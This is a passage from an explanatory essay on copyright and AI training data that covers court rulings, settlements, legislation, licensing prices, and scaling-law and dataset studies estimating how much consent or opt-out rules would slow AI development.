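Courts have mostly made it harder for rights holders to opt out. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a Dutch case in which judges rejected media companies' opt-out because their use of robots.txt excluded only certain AI bots. Taylor Wessing also reports that in May 2026 a Danish appeal court, citing the LAION ruling, rejected an opt-out that a property website had written in ordinary language. An artist who wants a valid opt-out in Europe therefore needs some technical knowledge, or a website host who has it.

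So the belief that artists had a stronger case in Europe was only partly right. American developers have to argue fair use case by case, while European developers start from a statute that permits copying for data mining unless the owner objects. Artists have better prospects in Europe where a model has memorised a work, or if the Munich reading is upheld. Ellen had wanted a carefully prepared European case, but the one that may now reach the EU's highest court involves a single preview picture, a nonprofit defendant and an opt-out written for human readers.

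### What lawmakers have done

The EU has gone furthest on disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. In the official template, companies must list their main datasets and, for scraped material, the largest web domains, but not individual works. An illustrator might learn that a developer had scraped ArtStation, but not whether it took her pictures. Artists could already learn more than this from LAION's public list in 2022.

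A draft European Parliament report, summarised by Hahn (2025) in *Fachanwalt für Urheber- und Medienrecht Fortbildung 2025*, proposed going further, with a register of opt-outs and a collective payment system. The register would make refusals easier to find, but artists would still have to opt out.

In Britain, the government proposed a similar exception with an opt-out, which the Center for Art Law said would turn the existing copyright framework upside down. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it, and in March 2026 ministers said it was no longer their preferred option, but they have not chosen a replacement. In August, the government responded to *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, saying only that a review would consider the idea. In October, the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to ask which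 minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

For now, artists in Britain have kept the existing law, under which a company probably needs permission to train a commercial model there. Australia may adopt an opt-out instead, according to a leaked plan reported in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

The Concept Art Association has put much of its effort into AB 412, a California disclosure bill it co-sponsors. Rights holders could ask a developer which of their works it had used, and the developer would have 30 days to list them, according to the Graphic Artists Guild. The bill exempts models built for non-commercial academic research and developers that publish their training data. It also exempts developers that avoid works registered with the Copyright Office, so it would do little for the many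 artists who never register. The bill had passed the state Assembly by July 2025, when Igelsrud (2025) asked artists to lobby the state Senate.

The TRAIN Act would create a similar right across the United States. A copyright owner who believed a developer had trained on their work could get a subpoena for the training records, and if the developer refused, courts would presume it had copied the work. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists two Democrats and two Republicans as the bill's Senate sponsors, and a bipartisan pair introduced it in the House in January 2026.

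Other federal proposals come closer to an opt-in. Giella lists three that would make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted material: the COPIED Act, a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the last of these in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without express prior consent, and artists would not have to win the argument about fair use first. Because the bill covers text as well as pictures, it would also apply to the general-purpose models that safety advocates fear.

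The White House opposes that approach. In its March 2026 framework, Giella reports, it said that training on copyrighted material is lawful and told Congress to leave fair use to the courts. It suggested that Congress consider a voluntary or collective licensing system, which would add a cost for developers without removing much training data. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. Neither the TRAIN Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has passed either chamber, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

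## What copyright claims have cost AI companies

Congress has not passed a law requiring consent, and Judge Orrick has not yet decided whether the image companies needed artists' permission. Authors, music publishers and a legal publisher have got further with their own suits, which are the best guide to how a win for artists would affect a developer.

### Two rulings about books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether companies may train language models on books without permission. The companies being sued both won on that question, but the judges gave different reasons, and one of the companies still ended up paying.

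In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. According to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), it had also stored more than seven million pirated books. Judge William Alsup found the models' training "quintessentially transformative" (Winters and Mechling, 2025, *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for 'Fair Use' of Copyrighted Material*) and also accepted the scanning of purchased books. But he ruled that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and sent that claim to trial.

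Alsup's ruling lets developers train without anyone's consent if they buy one copy of each book. It also helps artists less than it seems to, because LAION's software collected pictures from public web pages, and most illustrators therefore can't argue that their work was taken from a pirate library.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had downloaded books from pirate sites. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use and that the downloads were too, because their purpose was training. He left open only a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other downloaders.

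Chhabria ruled for Meta reluctantly. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if it never reproduces a sentence. Lawyers call this market dilution, and it falls under the fourth fair use factor. The authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it. They had argued instead that Llama reproduced their text, though in tests it never produced more than 50 words, and that they had lost licence fees. Chhabria found the second argument circular, since a company owes authors a fee only if the law already requires a licence.

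Alsup rejected the market dilution argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing authors. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like selling a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

If Orrick agrees with Chhabria, illustrators may have a better case than novelists, because a generator finishes a picture in seconds and illustrators may be able to document lost commissions. Chhabria's argument would also let a judge count losses from imitation of an artist's style, which copyright does not otherwise prevent. The U.S. Copyright Office supported the argument in 2025 but conceded that it was uncharted territory.

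Chhabria's opinion would be less encouraging to safety advocates. He called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. If the companies needed the books as much as they claimed, he wrote, they would find a way to pay for them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in its case, and neither binds Orrick.

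### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

In July 2025, Alsup let the authors represent everyone who owned a registered copyright in a book from two of the pirate collections. The final list came to about 482,000 books. Statutory damages for them would have been between $362 million and $72 billion. A jury was due to hear the case in December.

The parties filed a $1.5 billion settlement on 5 September 2025, and Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Final approval followed in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The payment comes to about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees, roughly four times the statutory minimum. It comes to about $214 per copy if spread over all seven million pirated copies, but many of those were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered them in time. Registration had also been a problem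 for McKernan, Ortiz and Rutkowski in the artists' case.

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. The settlement equals less than 2 percent of that sum, but this percentage understates the burden because Anthropic agreed to pay when it was much smaller. In September 2025 it had just raised $13 billion from investors, and the settlement equalled more than 11 percent of that. Even so, Anthropic could pay in four instalments over about two years, and it released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four days after the preliminary approval.

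The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. It covered only past copying, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes. It did not require Anthropic to ask permission for future training or set a precedent for other companies. The authors got a large payment from the first step of the safety proposal without reaching the second.

At the same rate, Sarah Andersen would receive about $50,000 for her 16 registered collections. A class with a million registered pictures would receive $3.1 billion, about three times Stability AI's valuation in 2022. But the authors negotiated after a judge had ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library, and the artists have no such ruling.

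### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, against Ross Intelligence. Ross was a start-up that sold legal research software in competition with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Ross had first asked for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* Fair Use.

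Ross wanted software that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions. It paid a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. A trial judge found that the contractor had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes. The judge ruled in 2025 that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against Ross (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria took the opposite view of such markets a few months later.

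On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

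The ruling has limits. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's software was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the generative AI suits, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. Mills therefore goes too far in claiming that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

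Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will matter in other cases. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) states the rights holders' view in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges should not have protected the headnotes at all and that their ruling damaged fair use. Ross intends to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

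Artists could argue that image generators also compete with the people whose work trained them. For now, though, the precedent binds federal judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while the artists sued in California. Getty's American case began in Delaware but is now in California too.

### Song lyrics in California

The next ruling on a generative model may come from Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. They want Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). If each song counts as one work, statutory damages would be between $374,000 and $75 million.

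Anthropic argues that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). It also says it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers reply that a company that did not need the lyrics had no excuse for copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

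The less a developer needs particular works, the weaker its excuse for taking them, which helps the publishers' argument. But the developer would also lose less by giving them up, so the same point is discouraging for safety advocates.

Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

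The publishers have a second, much larger suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* puts the claim at $3 billion, the statutory maximum for 20,000 songs. On 4 November a judge dismissed the claims but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

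The day after that dismissal, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the law on training as unsettled. The newspapers' and authors' combined case against OpenAI in New York is also awaiting a decision on fair use.

### The Munich rulings and the Google opinion

German judges have been harder on AI companies, at least where a model can reproduce the works. In November 2025, GEMA won a case against OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing, the judges found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of the lyrics, even though extracting them took further steps. They also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, although users had typed the prompts. GEMA won an injunction and damages, but OpenAI has appealed.

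This conflicts less with the London ruling in Getty's case than it seems to, because Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion had memorised its pictures. Penguin Random House is now trying GEMA's argument in Munich over a children's book series about a little dragon. It says ChatGPT reproduces the text and draws pictures resembling the dragon, Taylor Wessing reports. If the publisher wins, illustrators with well-known characters would have a useful precedent, though most illustrators have no character that famous.

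The clearest rejection of fair use for a generative model also comes from a Munich court, in GEMA's later case against Suno, but the ruling does not bind American judges.

The EU's highest court is considering a case that could matter much more. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over answers from its chatbot, Gemini, that contained parts of its articles. In 2025 a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice three main things:

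- whether a chatbot that shows parts of protected articles communicates them to the public
- whether training reproduces the articles, and if so whether the text and data mining exception allows it
- whether the provider is responsible when an answer to a user's prompt contains an article or part of one

In November 2026, an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. Law360 advises developers to stop their systems from reproducing news articles. A company can do this with filters and still train on the same data. For anyone hoping for a rule requiring consent, the court's ruling on training will matter most.

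### What licences and training runs cost

A developer that does not want to fight in court can buy licences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, put the market for licensed training data at $2.5 billion in early 2025. Few companies publish their licence terms, but the press has reported some prices. Several chief executives have also said how much training runs cost.

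| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement, per book | About $3,100, for past copying only |
| HarperCollins licence, per book | $5,000 for three years, half of it for the author |
| Bulk licence, per picture | 2 to 4 cents from Freepik; 5 cents to $1 from Photobucket |
| OpenAI's deal with News Corp | More than $250 million over five years |
| Training the first Stable Diffusion | About $600,000 |
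| Training GPT-4 | More than $100 million |
| Training the largest models of 2024 | About $1 billion |

In 2024, Reuters reported the picture prices and The Wall Street Journal reported the News Corp deal. The training costs come from statements by Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei. These figures are rough, and the newest models probably cost more to train.

Anthropic paid less per book to settle copyright claims than HarperCollins charged for a licence. At HarperCollins's price, licensing the 482,000 books in the settlement for three years would have cost $2.4 billion. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, because a buyer of that many books would surely have negotiated a discount and a licence also covers future use. Still, the settlement did not make unlicensed copying clearly more expensive than buying licences.

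The burden of licensing pictures depends heavily on a company's budget. At Freepik's prices, the roughly 485 million pictures in Stable Diffusion's first training stage would have cost $10 million to $19 million, or 16 to 32 times what Stability AI said it spent on computing for the model. A company spending $1 billion on a model could license the same pictures for less than 2 percent of that budget.

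### Large companies can pay, small ones may close

Anthropic's experience supports the view that copyright claims are a business cost. The company made the largest known copyright payment in American history, kept its models and later raised far more money than it paid. Delay also favours a company that is growing fast. The artists' summary judgment hearing is now set for September 2027, and the defendants may be much richer, or may no longer exist, by the time any damages are due.

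Ross is the best evidence for the opposite view. Thomson Reuters, a rich competitor, sued the start-up in May 2020. By the end of that year, Ross had announced that it would close because it could not raise money while the suit was pending, although no court had yet ruled against it on fair use.

In November 2025, Warner Music settled its suit against Suno in return for a partnership. Suno agreed to launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. No judge ordered these terms, which are the closest any of these cases has come to the consent rule safety advocates wanted. But Warner wanted a share of Suno's business, and had no reason to want less music generation once it was being paid. Universal is still suing Suno.

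Statutory damages could in principle ruin a large company too. The $72 billion maximum in *Bartz* was more than five times what Anthropic had just raised, which helps explain why it settled three months before trial. An injunction that took a company's main model off the market could do even more harm. But no American judge has issued one over the training of a generative model, and companies have paid far less than the maximum in damages. A small image company might well close after losing to artists, while the developers that safety advocates worry about most would probably pay and stay in business.

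### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

EFF thinks this is a reason for developers to win. In its view, training is probably fair use, and the lawsuits are mostly about gaining leverage in settlement talks. It grants that creators have a legitimate grievance, but says that stronger copyright would not protect their jobs from automation. Instead, it says, the lawsuits will decide "whether only companies with deep pockets can shape the future of AI". A university laboratory or a start-up may not be able to afford the licences that Google and OpenAI can.

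Widespread settlements would worry EFF almost as much as a loss in court. Large developers buy licences partly to avoid lawsuits, but each deal is evidence that a market for training data exists. Rights holders can then argue that unlicensed training harms that market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, makes this argument in a brief against OpenAI, saying that "robust licensing markets" already exist. If judges accept it, OpenAI's own deals could help rights holders win cases against smaller companies that never signed any.

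EFF expected the appeals court to reverse the ruling against Ross, but the court upheld it. EFF's economic argument is stronger, and the figures for Stable Diffusion support it, since licences could have cost many times as much as the computing.

Copyright Alliance's brief is only a partial reply. A working market shows that developers can buy licences, but not that small developers can afford them. Supporters of licensing can point to Fairly Trained, Ed Newton-Rex's certification scheme. The first nine companies it certified, in January 2024, were mostly small music businesses. Supporters can also argue that computing costs already keep nearly everyone from building the most capable models, so licence fees would make little difference there. Both points are fair, but the first concerns specialised products, and the second implies that the fees would not slow the leading developers much either.

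A fee tied to revenue would address part of EFF's concern. In 2024 GEMA proposed a licence under which generative music services would pay 30 percent of their net income. A student or a new company would owe little, and the fee would rise as a company grew, unlike Anthropic's settlement, a fixed sum that became small relative to the company's revenue. If lawmakers applied a similar rate to general-purpose models, it would take a large share of the money that large developers now spend on training.

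## Would consent rules have slowed the growth of AI models?

A licence fee costs a developer money, but a rule that lets rights holders refuse also reduces the data it can train on. The third step of the safety proposal depends on how much losing that data would hinder a developer. Some researchers have fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of text it was trained on. Others have trained models only on permitted material and compared them with ordinary ones.

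### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find out how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They counted text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

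A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and rises when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. This formula described the final loss of the team's models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict every next word. The team estimated it at 1.69.
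- N is the number of parameters. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- D is the number of training tokens. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. Doubling the text shrinks the last term by only about 18 percent. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to halve the tokens if it doubles the parameters.

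The team concluded that developers had been building models far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. The paper made data look much more important than it had before, and it came out seven months before the first LessWrong proposal to make developers license their data.

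DeepMind's published constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Matthew Barnett, one of the co-authors, had opposed an alliance with artists.

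### Losing nine tenths of the text

If a consent rule had left Chinchilla's developers with a tenth of their text, they could have used the same compute to train a model ten times as large. The table gives the formula's predicted loss for this case and two others, with both sets of constants.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
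| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| A tenth of the text, a larger model | 700 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.039 | 2.028 |
| A tenth of the compute, no limit on text | 22 billion | 443 billion | 0.1 | 2.039 | 2.053 |
| 8 percent less text, a slightly larger model | 76 billion | 1.29 trillion | 1 | 1.938 | 1.974 |

With the 2022 constants, the loss rises from about 1.94 to about 2.04. The larger model makes up for some of the missing text, but not nearly enough. Cutting the text by nine tenths raises the loss about as much as cutting the compute by nine tenths would if text were unlimited.

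Compute has grown fast enough that the developer could have made up for the lost text after a delay. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that compute for leading models grew four to five times a year, and the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth at five times a year since 2020. At those rates a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months, so the rule would have delayed the developer by about a year and a half. With the 2024 constants, losing the text is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about five, which is a delay of roughly a year.

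Better methods would shorten this further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. If efficiency triples each year while compute grows fivefold, developers make up a factor of ten in about ten months and a factor of five in about seven.

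The shortage would also make the model more expensive to run, since a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times the compute for every word it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which wastes some training compute but makes the models cheaper to run. A developer short of text could not train a small model this way.

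These delays apply only if the supply of permitted text keeps growing along with compute. If the supply stayed at 140 billion tokens, the last term of the formula would stay at 0.311, and no amount of compute could bring the loss below 2.00. On paper, a strict enough consent rule would therefore stop language models from reaching the loss Chinchilla achieved in 2022, rather than only delay them.

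### How far to trust the numbers

The example is only an illustration. Nearly all of the formula's evidence comes from models trained on each text at most once, so it can't show how much a developer would gain by training repeatedly on the text it was allowed to keep. The formula also counts a page of spam the same as a page of a textbook. And it predicts loss, which is related to what a model can do but does not measure whether the model is dangerous.

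The formula is less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which more than halved the error in predicting the effect of more data on one collection of training runs. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original advice about balancing model size and data holds up well. A large loss of text would probably hurt, but the exact number of months is unreliable.

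The example also doesn't show how much material a real consent rule would remove. Several teams have studied this by training models on the material that remained.

### Image generators trained on permitted pictures

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) first tested how many pictures an image generator needs. They trained copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million pictures from LAION's English list. On their automatic measures, quality was about the same with 10 million pictures as with 1.1 billion, and fell only with 1 million.

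They then collected photographs from Flickr whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, which are standard terms that let others reuse a work. They kept the roughly 67 million that allowed adaptations, of which only about 26 million also allowed commercial use. Fewer than a third of the photographs had alt text, so the team used the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe every picture.

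People then compared pictures from the new models with pictures Stable Diffusion 2 had made from the same prompts. They preferred the small CommonCanvas models 37 and 38 percent of the time. When the team trained a network about three times as large, the difference in preference was no longer statistically significant. The team had used a bigger model to make up for having less than 3 percent of the data, the same trade between model size and data as in the Chinchilla example.

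However, the model that performed equally well was trained on pictures that companies may not use commercially. BLIP-2 and the text encoder had been trained on LAION pictures, so the project still depended indirectly on unlicensed training. The models were also worse at faces, general photography and paintings. Illustrators might welcome the weakness at paintings. A consent rule could make generators worse at the pictures illustrators sell while hardly slowing the technology.

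Others have since used even less restricted material. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) contains 12.4 million pictures that are in the public domain or whose owners have waived their rights, slightly more than the 10 million that were enough in the LAION test. Spawning, the company behind Have I Been Trained, built an image generator called Public Diffusion from public domain pictures. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Jordan Meyer says that CommonCanvas has limited resolution, that its photographs can look "washy" and that its paintings lack detail. He had a rival product to promote, but the CommonCanvas team's own tests support his comment about paintings.

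Careful selection also seems to matter more than quantity. *MONET* (2026) describes an image generator with 4 billion parameters that was trained on a single open dataset and competes with many models trained on secret ones. A version trained on the selected pictures clearly beat one trained on 104 million pictures drawn at random from the original pool of 2.9 billion. Open data is not the same as licensed data, so *MONET* provides little direct evidence about consent. But if a developer can discard most of its pictures and get a better model, it can probably do without the work of many artists who would refuse consent.

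Permission from photographers does not settle every copyright problem. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from a CommonCanvas model trained only on Creative Commons photographs. This may be because people photograph costumes and toys. A Flickr user can license the photograph but not the character, so Disney could still have a complaint against a developer that had permission from every photographer.

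### Language models trained on open text

It is harder to find enough permitted text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered nearly eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. It comes from 30 sources, including government documents, court decisions, research papers, program code, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Most of these writers never thought about AI when they chose a licence, so the collection respects their licences but lacks the kind of consent that artists such as Karla Ortiz have asked for.

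The team trained two language models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, although those models, such as Meta's first Llama, were trained on unlicensed text. It was particularly good at programming and academic knowledge, and worse at everyday common sense. The team suspects it was worse at common sense because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports.

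In a smaller experiment, the team trained otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Common Pile did better on every test than those trained on the three other open collections. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, beat it on most tests. Open text was therefore slightly worse than the best unlicensed text at equal quantity, but not by enough to stop anyone building a useful model.

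The amount of training data is a bigger problem. By the time Comma came out, more than two years after the first Llama, developers had moved on to much larger training runs. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most of the team's tests. To train the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they warn that so much repetition probably brings diminishing returns.

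At roughly four bytes per token, the Common Pile contains about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, one eighteenth of what Qwen3 used. A realistic guess is therefore that a strict opt-in rule would cut the available text tenfold if developers bought no licences. A rich developer would buy some, and HarperCollins has already shown that book publishers will sell them. Still, this shortage of text is the best evidence that a consent rule could slow language models. Permitted text was enough to match a model from early 2023, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a frontier model of 2026.

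### What obeying opt-outs costs

An opt-out rule would remove much less data. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered a large collection of educational web pages, dropping every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full collection and one on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each.

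Respecting the opt-outs made hardly any difference to the scores. The model that respected them averaged 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the other averaged 42.5. This small lead is misleading because it comes from a single test on which random guessing gives 50 percent and both models scored below 58. Without that test, the average is 41.1 for the model that respected opt-outs and 41.4 for the other.

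The team then removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out another 4 percent of the tokens. The average afterward was 42.6. Republished articles help explain why so little changed. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents contained a long passage that also appeared on the New York Times website, and 0.267 percent still did in the reduced collection. Publishers who opt out thus have the same problem as illustrators with copies on other sites.

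Medicine was the clearest exception. When the team added the blocked medical sites back during the last stage of a longer training run, the score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0. A developer that wanted a medical model would have a reason to pay those publishers, but doing so would have little effect on its other models.

The Chinchilla formula gives similar results. With the 2022 constants, losing 8 percent of the text (the last row of the table above) is equivalent to losing about 4 percent of the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of nine days. With the 2024 constants there is practically no delay, because a slightly larger model makes up for the lost text.

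Fan and colleagues used small models, and they acknowledge that the effect might be larger for large models or if more sites opt out. Opt-outs increased sharply from mid-2023. Fan and colleagues, who cite the detailed audit in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), put the loss at 5 to 7 percent of the tokens in three widely used web collections by April 2024. But few sites have opted out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found an opt-out from AI training on about 1.33 percent of the websites it could reach, and estimated that it had missed at most another 0.41 percent. The share of text lost is higher than the share of sites because big publishers are more likely than small sites to block crawlers.

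A Swiss project has already trained a large open language model while respecting opt-outs. *Apertus* (2025) describes how its developers removed data from sites that had blocked popular AI crawlers, even if the data was collected before the block. Three of the project's leaders also supervised the study by Fan and colleagues. The project shows that a developer can respect opt-outs at this scale, but its developers did not train a second Apertus on the full data, so they did not measure what the model lost by excluding those sites.

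The next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), also had to handle images, and it gives the clearest figures on how much the default matters. It examines MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with their images. Excluding sites known to have opted out would remove about 2 percent of the collection. Keeping only sites whose crawler settings the team had on record would remove about 96 percent. Even the second rule is looser than an opt-in, because a site that allows crawlers has not necessarily agreed to anything.

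Legal uncertainty can also push a cautious developer toward the stricter default. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch project, left out all but the permissively licensed parts of Common Crawl, and so most of it, because EU law may recognise machine-readable refusals outside robots.txt, which Common Crawl's software could have missed. A large company with a legal budget would be less likely to leave out so much data.

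### Pictures and text

A consent rule that covered only pictures would barely affect the systems that safety advocates fear. Chinchilla was trained on web pages, books, news, program code and Wikipedia, but no pictures. Newer general-purpose models also accept pictures, and would be worse at reading charts and screenshots without training on pictures. But their ability to write software, plan or do research comes mostly from text and from practice on tasks, so it would remain even if artists won everything they wanted for pictures.

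Image generators also need less data relative to what is available. The CommonCanvas team threw away 99 percent of its LAION pictures without a measurable loss of quality. The Chinchilla formula implies that losing 90 percent of its data would set a language model back by a year or more. Developers of language models had less data to spare even without a consent rule. *ReScraper* (2026) describes the limited supply of public human writing as the current bottleneck in scaling and cites a projection that it will run out.

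Safety advocates therefore needed a rule that covered text and required developers to get permission before using it, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or a precedent from the artists' claim about copying during training.

### Synthetic data and practice on checkable tasks

Even a rule of this kind would slow developers only if they couldn't replace the missing text. One replacement is synthetic data from older models, such as BLIP-2's captions for CommonCanvas. A developer can also have a language model rewrite an article in several ways or produce worked solutions to exercises, and discard the bad results.

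How useful synthetic data would be under a consent rule depends on how lawmakers treat older models. Kandpal and colleagues left all model-written text out of the Common Pile because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. If a consent rule covered such output, developers would lose most of their synthetic data as well as the unlicensed work itself. If it didn't, a company that had scraped the web before the rule could train a new model on text from its old one. Newcomers couldn't do this, so the rule would favor the companies whose scraping had prompted it.

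Reinforcement learning offers another way around the shortage. A developer can give a model a problem whose answer software can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, the software rewards the ones that succeed, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The developer needs problems, reliable checks and a great deal of compute, but no more novels or newspaper articles.

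In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models largely with reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from reinforcement learning, which consent rules would hardly restrict.

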